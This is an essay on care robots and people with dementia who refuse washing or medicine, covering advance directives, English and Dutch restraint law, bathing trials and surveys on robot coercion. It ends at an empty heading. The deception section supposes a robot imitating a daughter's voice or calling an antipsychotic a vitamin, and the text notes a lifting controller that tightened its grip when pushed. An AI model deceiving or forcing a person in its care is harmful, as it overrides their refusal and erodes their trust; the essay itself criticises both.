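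Overruling a present wish is not always worse than overruling an earlier one. Following an earlier refusal avoids the problem of force, but it can still be wrong, and the results can be far graver. Margo would die of her pneumonia, while the woman would only be frightened for ten minutes. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concludes that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives.

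Smaller refusals are easier to honour. Suppose another woman once wrote, "No robot is ever to wash me", but now smiles when the robot comes in. If a human carer is available, following her earlier wish does almost no harm. If she would otherwise go unwashed, her present acceptance should take priority over that wish, much as Bentley's did.

The strongest argument for following the note is that the woman who wrote it may have cared about being clean as deeply as Margo cared about not living with dementia. Leaving her dirty would then let her down, even if she no longer knows it. This possibility justifies more effort, such as warming the room, sending for her daughter, or trying again after breakfast. The note could help justify force only if leaving her unwashed would cause serious harm, gentler methods had failed, she had clearly foreseen her own resistance, and someone with the authority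 to decide had examined the situation that day. Even then, the main justification would be preventing the harm, and the law limits restraint regardless of what she wrote.

### Preferences stored in a machine

An AI caregiver could store a person's wishes for decades and retrieve them instantly, which makes it easy to give them too much authority. It should first consider how old the wishes are. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of changing their minds without updating the record. Bentley's 1991 statement would then have had about a 66% chance of still matching her wishes eight years later, when she already had Alzheimer's. Mrs Cornel's revised directive was little more than a year old when she died, so the chance would have been about 94%. On Dworkin's view, this chance stops falling once the person can no longer competently change her mind, while on Dresser's it keeps falling, perhaps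 faster than before. The software should therefore ask people to review their instructions while they can, and keep every dated version, since Bentley's later document cast doubt on her first.

Instructions also need to be specific. "Always keep me clean" doesn't cover whether a robot may clean her or whether anyone may hold her arms. The software could ask about this when she records her wishes: "If you push the carer away, should they stop for good, try again later, or carry on?" Her answer would still need interpreting, but much less than "no nourishment or liquids" did.

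She should also know what she is agreeing to. *An Ethical Framework for Incorporating Digital Technology into Advance Directives* (Gloeckler, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, 2022) stresses that directives can promote autonomy only if the people writing them are well informed. Before giving instructions about a washing robot, the woman could try one, tell it to stop, and feel what happens. Dresser recommends that people planning for dementia also learn from those who live with it. The record should include what she saw and tried, so that a carer reading it years later can tell how much she knew.

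An AI system could predict the wishes of a woman with dementia from her old emails and shopping habits. Such a prediction might help a carer choose the right soap or music, but by Dworkin's standard, precedent autonomy does not apply to it, because she never made the decision. The software should keep predictions separate from her instructions and label them clearly, or her family may mistake a guess for a decision she made.

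A robot should not use force on the basis of a recording, even one that is recent, specific and well-informed. The recording can show what the woman wanted, but not whether this is the situation she had in mind, whether she is in pain, or whether her daughter could wash her peacefully in an hour. Arends had the judgement of two independent doctors, the staff and the family, and the review committee still thought she should have paused. A robot acting on a video file would have much less information. A clear voice from ten years ago may also sway people more than the mumbled "stop" they hear now, so a carer who watches the recording should also look at the woman herself.

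When she pushes the robot's arm away, it should therefore stop, cover her with a warm towel and call a carer or her proxy, the person legally entitled to decide for her. It can show them the note and describe what she did. It may offer the wash again later, since her note is a good reason to try more than once.

A recorded instruction has more authority when the machine only monitors the person, because following it requires no physical force. If a woman with dementia once wrote, "Leave the fall alarm on, even if I tell you to turn it off," the alarm can reasonably stay on while her proxy considers her present objection, provided that it only detects falls. Her instruction would not cover a bedroom camera installed years later.

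## When a person with dementia resists care

The carer who answers the robot's call finds the woman still angry and lying in soiled sheets under a warm towel. Her old note is some evidence of what she would want, but the carer can't learn from it why she fought or how to get her clean. Resisted care is care that a person, usually one with dementia, refuses, pushes away or fights. It is common enough that researchers have tested ways to avoid a struggle, and English law sets conditions for using force when those fail.

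### How often it happens and what provokes it

Of 129 people with advanced dementia in England, 88 had refused some help with washing, dressing or similar tasks in the past month, according to their carers, most of whom were relatives (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022, *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*). They refused in words, by clamping the jaw or by pushing the carer away. In an American hospital, patients rejected care in 43 of 88 observed encounters, though the study included only 16 patients (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021, *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*).

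Bathing causes the most trouble. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that 20 to 40% of nursing home residents with dementia hit, kick, scream or otherwise become agitated in the bath, and many stay upset for hours. Washing the hair, armpits, genitals or feet is especially likely to cause agitation, and so is starting without warning.

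People with dementia usually resist care for ordinary reasons. They may be cold, hungry, in pain or hurried, or they may not recognise the carer and think a stranger is undressing them. According to *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, some people say no because they don't understand the question or can't remember how things usually go. Regier, Choi and Gitlin (2019), in *Rejection of Care in Persons with Dementia*, studied 250 people and found more rejection where the carer was less close to the person or spoke to them more negatively. A robot has some of the same disadvantages, because it has no family bond with the person and its intentions are hard to read. But it can keep the water at the right temperature, and it doesn't need to hurry to get to other residents.

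Pain deserves attention first because carers can often treat it. In Shaw's hospital study, each one-point drop in a patient's pain score was associated with 63% lower odds of rejecting care. If the risk was 49%, those lower odds would correspond to a risk of about 26%. The study only observed patients, so something else may explain part of the link.

### Talking down to people

Carers often use what researchers call elderspeak with older people: a sing-song voice, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". In the hospital study, elderspeak made up 28.7% of the time nurses spent talking to patients. When its share was 15 percentage points lower, the odds of patients rejecting care were 62% lower. A one-point difference in pain score was associated with about the same difference in odds.

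Williams, Perkhounkova and Herman (2017), in *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care*, tested whether training could reduce staff's use of elderspeak, or baby talk. They randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to a short training course or to a control group, and filmed 29 staff caring for 27 residents. Trained staff used less elderspeak, and residents resisted less where elderspeak had fallen more. The random assignment supports the first finding better than the second, because staff may also use less elderspeak when a resident becomes calmer.

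In *The two faces of elderspeak*, García (2026) argues that the short, simple sentences of elderspeak help people understand, and that they mainly become patronising when combined with an exaggerated tone. Designers can therefore give a robot plain sentences and an ordinary adult voice. García also quotes an exchange from a British hospital in which a patient swore that the carer was hurting them and the carer answered, "We're nearly finished now." A politer tone would not have improved that answer much, because the patient needed the carer to stop and find out what hurt.

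### Changing the bath

In 2004 Sloane and colleagues published a randomised trial of two gentler ways to wash people. In person-centred showering, the nursing assistant adapts the shower to the resident's preferences and comfort. In a towel bath, the resident stays in bed while the assistant cleans her with warm, damp towels that also keep her covered. The trial involved 37 nursing assistants and 73 residents who became agitated during bathing, in 15 nursing homes. According to Gozalo's team, aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showering and by 60% with towel baths, compared with 7% in the control group.

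These figures compare each group with its own earlier behaviour. *Dementia Appendix G* (2017), from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, compares person-centred showering directly with usual care and reports a less striking result. Residents committed about one fewer aggressive act per 15 minutes and showed less discomfort. They also spent 8.9 percentage points less time agitated or aggressive, but the margin of error ran from 23.4 points less to 5.6 points more. For towel baths, the drop was 11.2 points, which NICE also found compatible with no effect. NICE rated the evidence low to moderate in quality, partly because there was no information on people who dropped out.

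Gozalo and colleagues then tried the training in six New York homes, where a few staff learned the methods and taught their colleagues. Observers recorded behaviour in 30-second intervals. Among the 116 residents they could follow throughout, the share of intervals with any aggression or agitation fell from 21.2% to 17.3%, a relative drop of 18.6%. The original trial had chosen residents who were already agitated in the bath, while this one took a broader group, and training is probably less effective when colleagues pass it on. Still, the gentler methods didn't take staff more time, as baths became a minute and a half shorter on average.

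*Reduction of Behavioral Psychological Symptoms of Dementia by Multimodal Comprehensive Care* describes a 93-year-old woman whose incontinence pad took six minutes to change by the usual method. She was aggressive for a quarter of that time. When nurses made eye contact, talked to her more and touched her reassuringly, the change took just over two minutes and she accepted it peacefully. This is only one patient, and successes like hers are more likely to be published than failures.

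On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the New York observers' agreement was 0.85 on whether a resident had grabbed the carer, but only 0.27 on whether she was calling for help or protesting. Software trained on labels like these would probably learn to recognise a grab long before it could recognise a protest.

The trials also count a bath as better if the resident protests less, which doesn't mean she agrees to it. Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* that the training video's assumptions about bathing and refusal have received little critical attention. A resident may stop shouting because the towels are warm, or because she has learned that shouting achieves nothing. The first explanation is more likely if she also looks comfortable, so the discomfort scores deserve as much attention as the counts of aggression.

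### What carers do that works

*How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent review, drawing on 71 sources and 15 interviews. It concludes that people with dementia are more likely to accept care if they trust the carer and feel safe. It recommends stopping when asked, both to build trust and to give the person a sense of control. These findings challenge the idea that giving in to a stop request makes the next wash harder.

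The review by Backhouse and colleagues covers explanations more than measured effects, and they rated only six sources as highly rigorous. One of the 15 people they interviewed had dementia. The interviewees disagreed about whether carers should work quickly. A home care worker said that with some people you get one chance and should "quickly get that pad in", while another professional thought haste was almost never necessary if the carer had done everything else well.

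Persuasion, firm commands and restraint also made people more likely to accept care, by making them feel compelled. The review leaves these methods out of its model. Some interviewees thought them acceptable as a last resort, but others thought they made refusal more likely, and the review warns that such pressure may work once but erode trust later. For a robot that helps someone wash every morning, completing one wash this way could be not worth making many later ones harder.

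Training carers in dementia does not guarantee fewer refusals. In the English survey, after adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that people refused care about as often whether or not their carers had dementia training. They suggest that either the training has no effect or carers don't apply it. The bathing trials support the second explanation, because their training changed what staff did with the water and towels. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, found that carers relied mainly on knowing the person. A robot can store the fact that a person likes her face washed last, but only after someone has noticed it.

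### Best interests and Mr B

If the woman lacks capacity for this decision, English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, requires others to act in her best interests, which are broader than what is medically best for her. The person deciding must consider all the relevant circumstances, including her past and present wishes and feelings, and must help her take part as far as practicable. Her note and her push are both evidence of those wishes and feelings, and the Act does not rank one above the other.

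Jackson's ruling in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) shows most clearly how much weight a present refusal can carry. The case was heard in the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity. Mr B was 73, had lived with severe mental illness for about half a century, and had a badly infected foot. He would probably die within days without an amputation, but might live for about three years with one. He heard the voices of angels and believed his leg would heal with proper care. The judge found that he could not weigh the medical evidence.

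The hospital argued that the wishes of someone without capacity carry less weight in principle. The judge, Jackson, disagreed, writing that incapacity is "not an 'off-switch'" for a person's rights. A person with capacity could reasonably refuse this operation, so Mr B should not lose that option simply because he was ill. Jackson also wrote that in some cases the wishes of a person without capacity deserve little weight or none.

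Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked to him for more than an hour. Mr B had opposed amputation for a year, and said he didn't want it even if he was going to die. Staff would have had to sedate him for the operation and afterwards. He would never live in his own home again, and losing the foot would constantly remind him that others had ignored him. A psychiatrist had favoured surgery "by a very fine margin", and the Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, agreed. Jackson refused permission to operate and distinguished between "fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them". If Mr B had changed his mind, the surgeons could still have operated.

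Forcing a wash on someone does less damage than forcing an amputation, because a wash is brief and reversible. But it also does much less good, and a judge let Mr B die rather than force an amputation on him. Jackson's comparison with people who have capacity is useful here. Many of them skip a shower, so a woman with dementia should be able to skip one too. Very few would choose to lie in faeces all day, so if she refuses to be cleaned, she is more likely to be objecting to how someone is doing it. She might only want a warmer cloth, whereas no change of method could have made the amputation acceptable to Mr B.

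### When a carer may use force

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or by restricting their movement, whether or not they resist. Holding the woman's wrist is restraint, and so is telling her that two people will hold her if she doesn't lie still.

The Act protects a carer who does this only if two conditions are met in addition to incapacity and best interests. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the woman herself, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A smell that bothers other residents doesn't satisfy the first condition, and neither does a shift that ends at noon, but broken skin might. The second condition limits how hard and how long anyone may hold her. A hand on her forearm for half a minute may be proportionate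 where a ten-minute struggle in the shower would not be.

Restraint that is frequent or severe enough can amount to a deprivation of liberty, a confinement that requires separate legal authority and independent checks. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that since 2014 people without capacity had counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were content. On 2 June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that test. Carers and officials must now consider the type, duration, effects and manner of all the restrictions together. Someone who lacks legal capacity can consent to her living arrangements if she has a basic understanding of them and shows that she accepts them.

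Under the new test her objections matter much more. The justices said overruled objections and physical force are likely to be "clear indicators" of confinement. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care, lists pushing staff away during care as a form of objection. The ruling is about where and how people live, so it doesn't settle whether a carer should finish a particular wash. But if a woman fights her care every morning, her case should now be referred for review.

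The drawback is that quiet people may lose protection. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The department acknowledges part of the problem in its guidance, warning that compliance is not necessarily consent and that sedatives or fear can stop someone from objecting. An AI caregiver's records could make this problem better or worse. A reviewer can see a pattern if the AI records that she pushed its arm away on 19 mornings out of 30, but has no evidence that she objected if it records only "wash completed".

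### The Dutch Act and the UN convention

The Netherlands regulates coercion in care more by requiring planning beforehand than by judging it afterwards. Its Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability, including those living at home. Under the Act's "no, unless" rule, care against someone's will is allowed only to prevent serious harm, when no voluntary alternative remains and the measure is suitable and proportionate. Outside emergencies, the care team must first discuss alternatives with someone from another discipline and write the measure into a care plan, initially for no more than three months. Extending it requires advice from people further removed from the person's care.

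An English carer can decide at the bedside that holding the woman's arm is necessary and defend that decision later if anyone complains, whereas a Dutch team that expects to hold her arm every morning has to explain in advance why nothing else will do. The Dutch Act also treats some measures, such as restricting the movement of a person who can't decide about it, as involuntary even if she doesn't resist. This is nearly the opposite of the Supreme Court's new emphasis on contentment, and it protects people who have given up objecting. The Dutch approach requires more paperwork, which a busy team might try to avoid by describing a hold as "support". It still suits machines better, because someone has to configure a machine beforehand anyway.

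A more basic objection to English law is that it may not comply with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to respect a disabled person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that decisions for adults should no longer rest on their best interests. If nobody can establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. *The Place of Wishes and Feelings in Best Interests Decisions* (Series, 2016) cites a 2016 discussion paper that reported a consensus at consultation meetings that the Mental Capacity Act does not comply with the convention.

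The committee is right to be concerned, because "best interests" can easily come to mean what the carer prefers. But the proposed replacement doesn't settle hard cases. *Getting the stages of the capacity test in the right order*, from the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a 2021 case about TM, a man of about 42 who refused to have both legs amputated below the knee. Like Mr B, TM believed he would recover without surgery. He preferred to keep his legs, but his will may well have been to live. The woman who wrote "Always keep me clean" and now pushes the cloth away presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

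In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggested a compromise in which those deciding for a person would presume that her wishes determine her best interests unless there was good reason to depart from them. Jackson thought this would just move the argument to what counts as a good reason. That is a fair criticism when the decision is made by a judge, who can hear experts and spend an hour with the patient. A carer who is partway through washing someone can't do that, and an AI caregiver has even less to go on, so what they presume at the start will decide most cases. Both should presume that a request to stop should be honored.

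### The wash, worked through

The robot has already stopped, covered the woman and called a carer. The carer should look for a cause before trying again. Suppose the carer finds that the woman's hip hurts when anyone rolls her onto her left side, that the room is cold, and that the woman may not have heard the robot announce the wash because the television was on. The carer turns up the heating, switches off the television and gives the painkiller that is due.

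She also looks at the skin, because its condition determines how long care can wait. If the skin is clean and dry, a shower can wait until tomorrow or the day after, but urine and faeces need cleaning off sooner. Backhouse's team mention urine burns as one result of incomplete care, and faeces generally irritate skin faster than urine does. No single time limit fits everyone, since thin skin, diarrhoea and existing sores all shorten the time. A nurse should therefore set the limit for this woman in advance, and the robot should know when someone last changed her pad.

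Delay becomes harmful when it is likely to damage the skin or make existing damage worse. This woman has been lying in soiled sheets since morning, so the wash can't be put off much longer. If her skin is red but unbroken, the carer can probably wait 40 minutes for the painkiller to work, but not until evening. If her skin is open or bleeding, the carer should call a nurse and try the wash again at once. Fever or sudden confusion would need medical help whether or not she is washed.

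After 40 minutes the carer returns and changes the method. She greets the woman by name, sits down beside her, and talks for a minute before mentioning the wash. She gives the woman a warm cloth to hold and asks her to help. She uses a towel bath and rolls her onto her right side. Only the soiled skin and the sheet are urgent, so she leaves the hair, face and feet for a better day.

If the woman pushes the carer away again, the carer stops again and changes something else, perhaps by sending for the daughter. Changing the method helps more than persistence, because someone whose hip hurts will refuse the third wash for the same reason as the first. Three independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, would get the woman clean seven times in eight, but attempts that repeat the same mistake are not independent.

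If all of this fails and the woman's skin is starting to break, the conditions for restraint may be met, but only for the part of the wash that prevents the harm. One carer might hold her hand away for half a minute while another cleans the sore area and slides in a fresh pad. They should tell her what they are doing, stop as soon as it is done, and leave her hair alone. If they expect to need the same hold tomorrow, it is no longer an unforeseen emergency, and they should ask for a review of her pain, medicines and care plan.

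### Whether a robot may restrain her

The Mental Capacity Act's protection from liability depends on what the carer reasonably believes at the time. A robot has no legal liability and probably doesn't hold beliefs in the sense the Act intends, so the protection would have to belong to a human. A programmer who decided last year that the robot may hold wrists doesn't seem to qualify, because the programmer had no belief about this woman this morning. A care home manager who switched the feature on but was absent when the robot used it doesn't seem to qualify either.

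A carer in the room is in a stronger legal position. Carers already restrain people with equipment such as bed rails and lap belts, and this legally counts as the carer's own act. If she has judged that a brief hold is necessary and tells the robot to keep the woman's arm still while she cleans the sore, she could plausibly claim the same protection. She would need to know how hard the robot holds and be able to release it instantly, because otherwise she could hardly reasonably believe that the force was proportionate. This argument rests on the wording of the Act, and a court might disagree.

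A robot could have some advantages over human carers when a person has to be held during care. It could keep its grip below a fixed limit and record the force throughout, while two tired carers may bruise someone without noticing. It also wouldn't lose its temper. But most of the difficulty is in knowing when to let go, because the amount of force that is proportionate can change within seconds, as when a person stops struggling because she can't breathe properly. Miller and colleagues' lifting controller learned to tighten its hold when pushed, which shows how easily a machine can get this wrong.

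A robot acting alone should therefore not restrain anyone to finish a wash. This will occasionally leave someone dirty for longer than is good for her, particularly at home, where help may be an hour away. *Autonomy conquers all*, a study of home nurses, notes that forced care is already common there. Letting unsupervised robots use force would make it easier to do and harder to notice. If a person often resists cleaning she needs, she needs a human nearby, and a provider that can't supply one shouldn't have the robot restrain her instead.

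### Deception and hidden medicine

Carers who dislike force sometimes deceive people instead. The mildest forms are barely deceptive, such as saying it's "just a quick wash" or singing while washing the person. The review by Backhouse and colleagues lists both as strategies and also recommends going along with the person's reality. One home care worker said that if someone thinks their dad will be home at teatime, then he will be, because correcting them only causes distress.

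The most important consideration is whether the woman can still refuse. She can notice the cloth and push it away if the carer sings to her, but not if someone has put a sedative in her tea so that she won't wake during the wash. Sedating her this way might be kinder than holding her down for a painful procedure she badly needs. But like the sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee, it hides how she would have responded, so nobody would find out about the sore hip.

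Hiding medicine needs at least as much justification as using force openly. If a person with dementia has capacity, hiding a drug they have refused overrides their decision. If they lack capacity, the people responsible must decide that the drug is in the person's best interests and that the person will not take it openly in any form. A pharmacist should check that crushing the tablet or mixing it with food is safe. The department's guidance lists signs that a person may be objecting to their confinement, including covert use of a medicine they object to and sedatives that impair their ability to object.

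Better care can reduce the need for drugs. In the New York homes, 29 of 101 residents with complete records were taking antipsychotics before the bathing training and 20 afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison of the same residents, so other changes in the homes may have contributed. Even so, it would be hard to justify sedating someone for a bath before trying gentler methods, such as using a warm towel.

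AI caregivers make some deceptions much easier. A robot could imitate the voice of a woman's daughter and say, "It's me, Mum, let's get you clean." The woman might relax at once, and no one would have handled her roughly. But she would be accepting help from her daughter, who is not there, and if she opened her eyes and saw the machine, she might reasonably never trust either of them again. Playing a message her daughter recorded for the purpose, and introducing it as a recording, would keep much of the comfort. A dispenser that tells a man his antipsychotic is a vitamin deceives him in the same way. It should instead report that he refused the tablet.

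## What people think a care robot should do

When a man refuses a tablet, a dispenser can report the refusal and leave the decision with him. A more forceful machine could argue with him, call his daughter or put the tablet in his mouth. Researchers have asked the public, older people and carers which of these responses they would accept. Most of the answers come from vignettes, which are short invented stories with a few details changed between readers.

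### Forcing someone to take medicine

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) examines how people judge the most extreme response, forcing treatment on a patient. In the study's story, set in 2035, a nurse called Lena looks after a patient in involuntary treatment who refuses medicine. The chief physician insists on the medicine, but Lena knows that the patient could do without it. In one version she forces the patient to take it, and in another she disobeys the physician and respects the refusal. Some participants read that Lena was human and others that she was an advanced robot. They rated her decision on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

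The first experiment took place in a public library in Espoo, Finland, with 135 visitors. They rated forced medication 0.97 points lower when a robot did it. When Lena respected the refusal, the robot and the human scored about the same. The researchers found the same pattern in later experiments:

- Among 981 people online, the robot scored 0.58 points lower for using force when the story described Lena as competent, and 0.68 lower when it described her as incompetent.
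- Among 268 library visitors in Helsinki, the gap was 0.56 points if the patient was well the next day and 0.70 if the patient had died.
- Another 500 people online judged the robot more harshly for using force, whether the order came from a human doctor or an AI.

These gaps are moderate. A robot that respected the refusal scored about as well as a human, so a general dislike of robots doesn't explain them. But the story makes force look needless, since Lena knows the medicine isn't essential. Participants might be more tolerant of a robot that forced someone to take a drug they would die without.

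The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, about a robot that forces a patient to take medicine. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control, and many forgot that the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing to the patient, but many others said they could at least ask a human to explain. A few residents who needed the most care were less troubled and supposed they would get used to anything. They seemed resigned rather than approving, which suggests that the people most exposed to such a robot may be the least likely to complain.

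In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), two researchers asked readers about Annie, an older woman at home who one day refuses the medicine her robot reminds her to take. The researchers later gave a fuller version to 223 people in the United States, varying the illness Annie would develop without the medicine. Respondents marked which of twelve responses they would permit the robot. They agreed that it should not restrain her and force the medicine on her, even if she would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia. So respondents seem to oppose force even when the medicine is important, although none of the illnesses in the survey was fatal.

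### Pressure without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted Lena's story to leave out the force. Their patient is a woman receiving care at home who has a physical illness and no cognitive problems. She refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then says either that she respects the decision, or that she does not accept it and the woman will have to take the medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 524 adults, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, to versions with a human or a robot Lena.

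| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

When Lena rejected the refusal, she lost about 1.5 points for warmth and gained about 0.3 each for competence and trustworthiness. Soares and colleagues see a dilemma for designers, because people want a nurse to have all three qualities, but the loss was much larger than the gains. Lena gained trust only if she had talked about the medicine's benefits. The trust questions were also about whether she was reliable, sincere and honest, and someone could think a nurse was all three without wanting her in their home.

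Participants found the robot's decisions about as acceptable as the human's, even when Lena rejected the refusal. This differs from the Finnish results, perhaps because Lena only spoke and never touched the patient. The story also described the human nurse as following instructions from an AI system, which made the two versions more alike. Participants did hold the human more responsible (4.44) than the robot (3.30).

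Survey respondents accepted that the robot could ask Annie again to take her medicine, whatever her illness. For the four mildest illnesses, they mostly rejected pressure such as shutting off her television or blocking the doorway until she took it. They were more divided over such pressure when the illness was severe. The survey did not establish how many times the robot may ask before asking also becomes pressure.

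*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The groups were part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a home robot for older people. One story the groups discussed was about Marie, who has leg ulcers and needs to move around. Her robot suggests several times a day that they walk to the window. She finds walking uncomfortable, fears falling and ignores the suggestions, but tells the nurse that she is moving more.

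Participants generally wanted someone to persuade Marie or bargain with her. A Dutch carer suggested letting her adjust the schedule. Participants approved of persuasion as long as she could still say no, but many doubted that a robot could persuade her and wanted a human to step in. Some valued a robot's ability to persist when a human would tire. Others feared that it would wear her down until she complied, which they regarded as coercion. Participants therefore wanted a time limit on the robot's pressure, after which her wishes would prevail.

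Some participants also feared that a robot might force a person through painful movements, and found this unacceptable even as therapy. If their view is widely shared, few people would want a robot to keep stretching the man's elbow after he says "stop". But the ACCOMPANY robot couldn't force Marie to move. It could encourage her to move or refuse to fetch her a drink, so participants were partly reacting to a more powerful robot than the one in the story.

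### Alarms and earlier agreements

Participants usually put the older person's wishes first, but made an exception for serious danger. The clearest example is Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law then had to take turns staying with him. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he doesn't want them rushing over each time.

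The most common view in every group was that the robot should call for help even if Louis objects. Many participants would give him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. He could also choose whom the robot called, but he couldn't turn the alarm off completely.

The delay is a good compromise because it deals with Louis's complaint. If he rejects even that, an alarm he can't turn off is hard to justify by his own good alone, since he knows what happened last time. His family and carers have a stronger argument when they appeal to their own needs. A British carer said that without alerts they would have no peace of mind and could not go on supporting him at home. Family and carers may reasonably limit what they will do, although Louis could find it hard to tell such a limit from a threat.

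The Annie survey also suggests that people accept alerts more readily than coercion. For the three most severe illnesses, respondents agreed that the robot could record her refusal and inform her doctor or a trusted person. They agreed less about this when the illness was milder.

Some ACCOMPANY participants settled disputes by assuming that the person had accepted certain terms before the robot arrived. A Dutch participant said that people who choose such a robot "have to accept the things it does". This treats consent to having the robot as a promise to accept its later actions, but someone who agreed to have a washing robot can still refuse a particular wash.

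In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues discuss the 55 older participants separately. They think nobody should compel a person to cooperate, but that the provider could reasonably take the robot back if the person refuses to work with it. That may be fair for a robot lent to help Marie walk. It would be much harsher for a woman who can't get out of bed without one, because she might fear losing her care each time she said "stop". A fairer agreement would set how many times the robot may remind her and whom it may call, while leaving her free to refuse.

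### Lifting, monitoring and life support

People also judge care robots differently depending on the task. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* found that health-care workers expected less of robots that help patients into bed than of robots that deliver supplies or monitor vital signs.

The workers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) rated bed robots and monitoring robots lower on ethical questions than robots that deliver supplies or assist with mobility. They could therefore expect a monitoring robot to work well and still have ethical doubts about it. The Korean nursing-home workers who ranked moving people first were answering a different question, about which jobs they wanted to hand over to machines.

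A stop request can also be a request to end life support. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. When the patient was in a coma, participants generally approved less of an AI doctor turning off life support than of a human doctor doing so. In one experiment, 830 people read about a conscious, dying patient who could not breathe properly and repeatedly told the doctor that he no longer wanted to suffer. When the doctor removed his respirator, participants rated the robot 0.29 points lower than the human, a difference that could be due to chance.

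The researchers suggest that people may stop holding robots to a stricter standard when the robot is doing what a conscious patient wants. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which participants penalised the robot only for overriding the patient. But the evidence is weak, and the researchers call the work exploratory. The true gap could have been as large as 0.70 points, and the robot scored significantly lower when it never started the treatment, even though that patient had expressed the same wish.

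### Why approval is not enough

Most participants in the experiments were judging a stranger's care. Only 11.5% of those in *Ethics 4.0* said they had ever needed care themselves, and half of Annie's respondents were 34 or younger. The Finnish residents and the older ACCOMPANY participants were closer to the situation, but they too were responding to stories. A reader doesn't hear the patient cry out or feel the robot's grip, and may judge differently from someone who does.

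The stories also give readers facts that a real robot would have to work out. Readers know that Lena's patient has refused, and in *Ethics 4.0* they also know that she has no cognitive problems. A robot washing a woman with dementia may not know what her "stop" means or whether she can make the decision. Readers' answers are most useful once those questions are settled, and give little guidance on how cautious the robot should be until then.

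The focus group findings may reflect what the researchers expected to find. Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first. They wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between six values they had chosen, then searched the transcripts for those values. Two people coded the English transcripts independently, which guards against one person's misreading but not against a shared expectation. The safety exception is more persuasive because it went against the ranking Draper and Sorell had proposed.

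Even a perfect survey would only show what people approve of, and some of these judgments depend on things that shouldn't matter. Participants in Helsinki rated Lena's decision lower if the patient died the next day of a sudden illness that Lena could not have foreseen. In the online experiment, participants approved more of an incompetent human nurse when she forced the medicine on the patient than when she respected the refusal. A patient doesn't lose the right to refuse because the nurse is bad at her job, though participants may have thought that a bad nurse should follow orders.

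In *Ethics 4.0*, participants gave the nurse, Lena, an average moral acceptability score of 4.54 when she told a woman with no cognitive problems that she would have to take the medicine. That is lower than the score for accepting the refusal, but above the midpoint of 4. The woman's refusal is still valid, however many people would side with the nurse.

People's reasons are often more useful than their ratings. Some residents wanted to be able to question a nurse, and that concern matters whether or not most people share it. A robot could partly address it by explaining who ordered the medicine and connecting the patient to that person, but this still wouldn't justify forcing her to take the medicine.

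Surveys can also help designers choose default settings for people who haven't yet said what they want. A fall alarm might wait ten minutes by default before calling anyone. When the robot is installed, someone should ask Louis whether he would prefer five minutes or twenty, and whether it should call a neighbour instead of his daughters-in-law.

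## Decision rules a machine could follow

A fall alarm that waits ten minutes before calling a neighbour follows a decision rule, which Louis can adjust by changing the number of minutes. A robot that lifts, stretches or washes people needs a rule for what to do when they say "stop". In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning in any care robot then on sale. They propose test cases, such as a patient who refuses to take a tablet. They accept that several answers may be defensible, but want makers to choose each one deliberately.

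Designers can write a rule themselves or have software learn one. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) calls the first approach top-down, the second bottom-up, and a mixture of the two hybrid.

### Always stop

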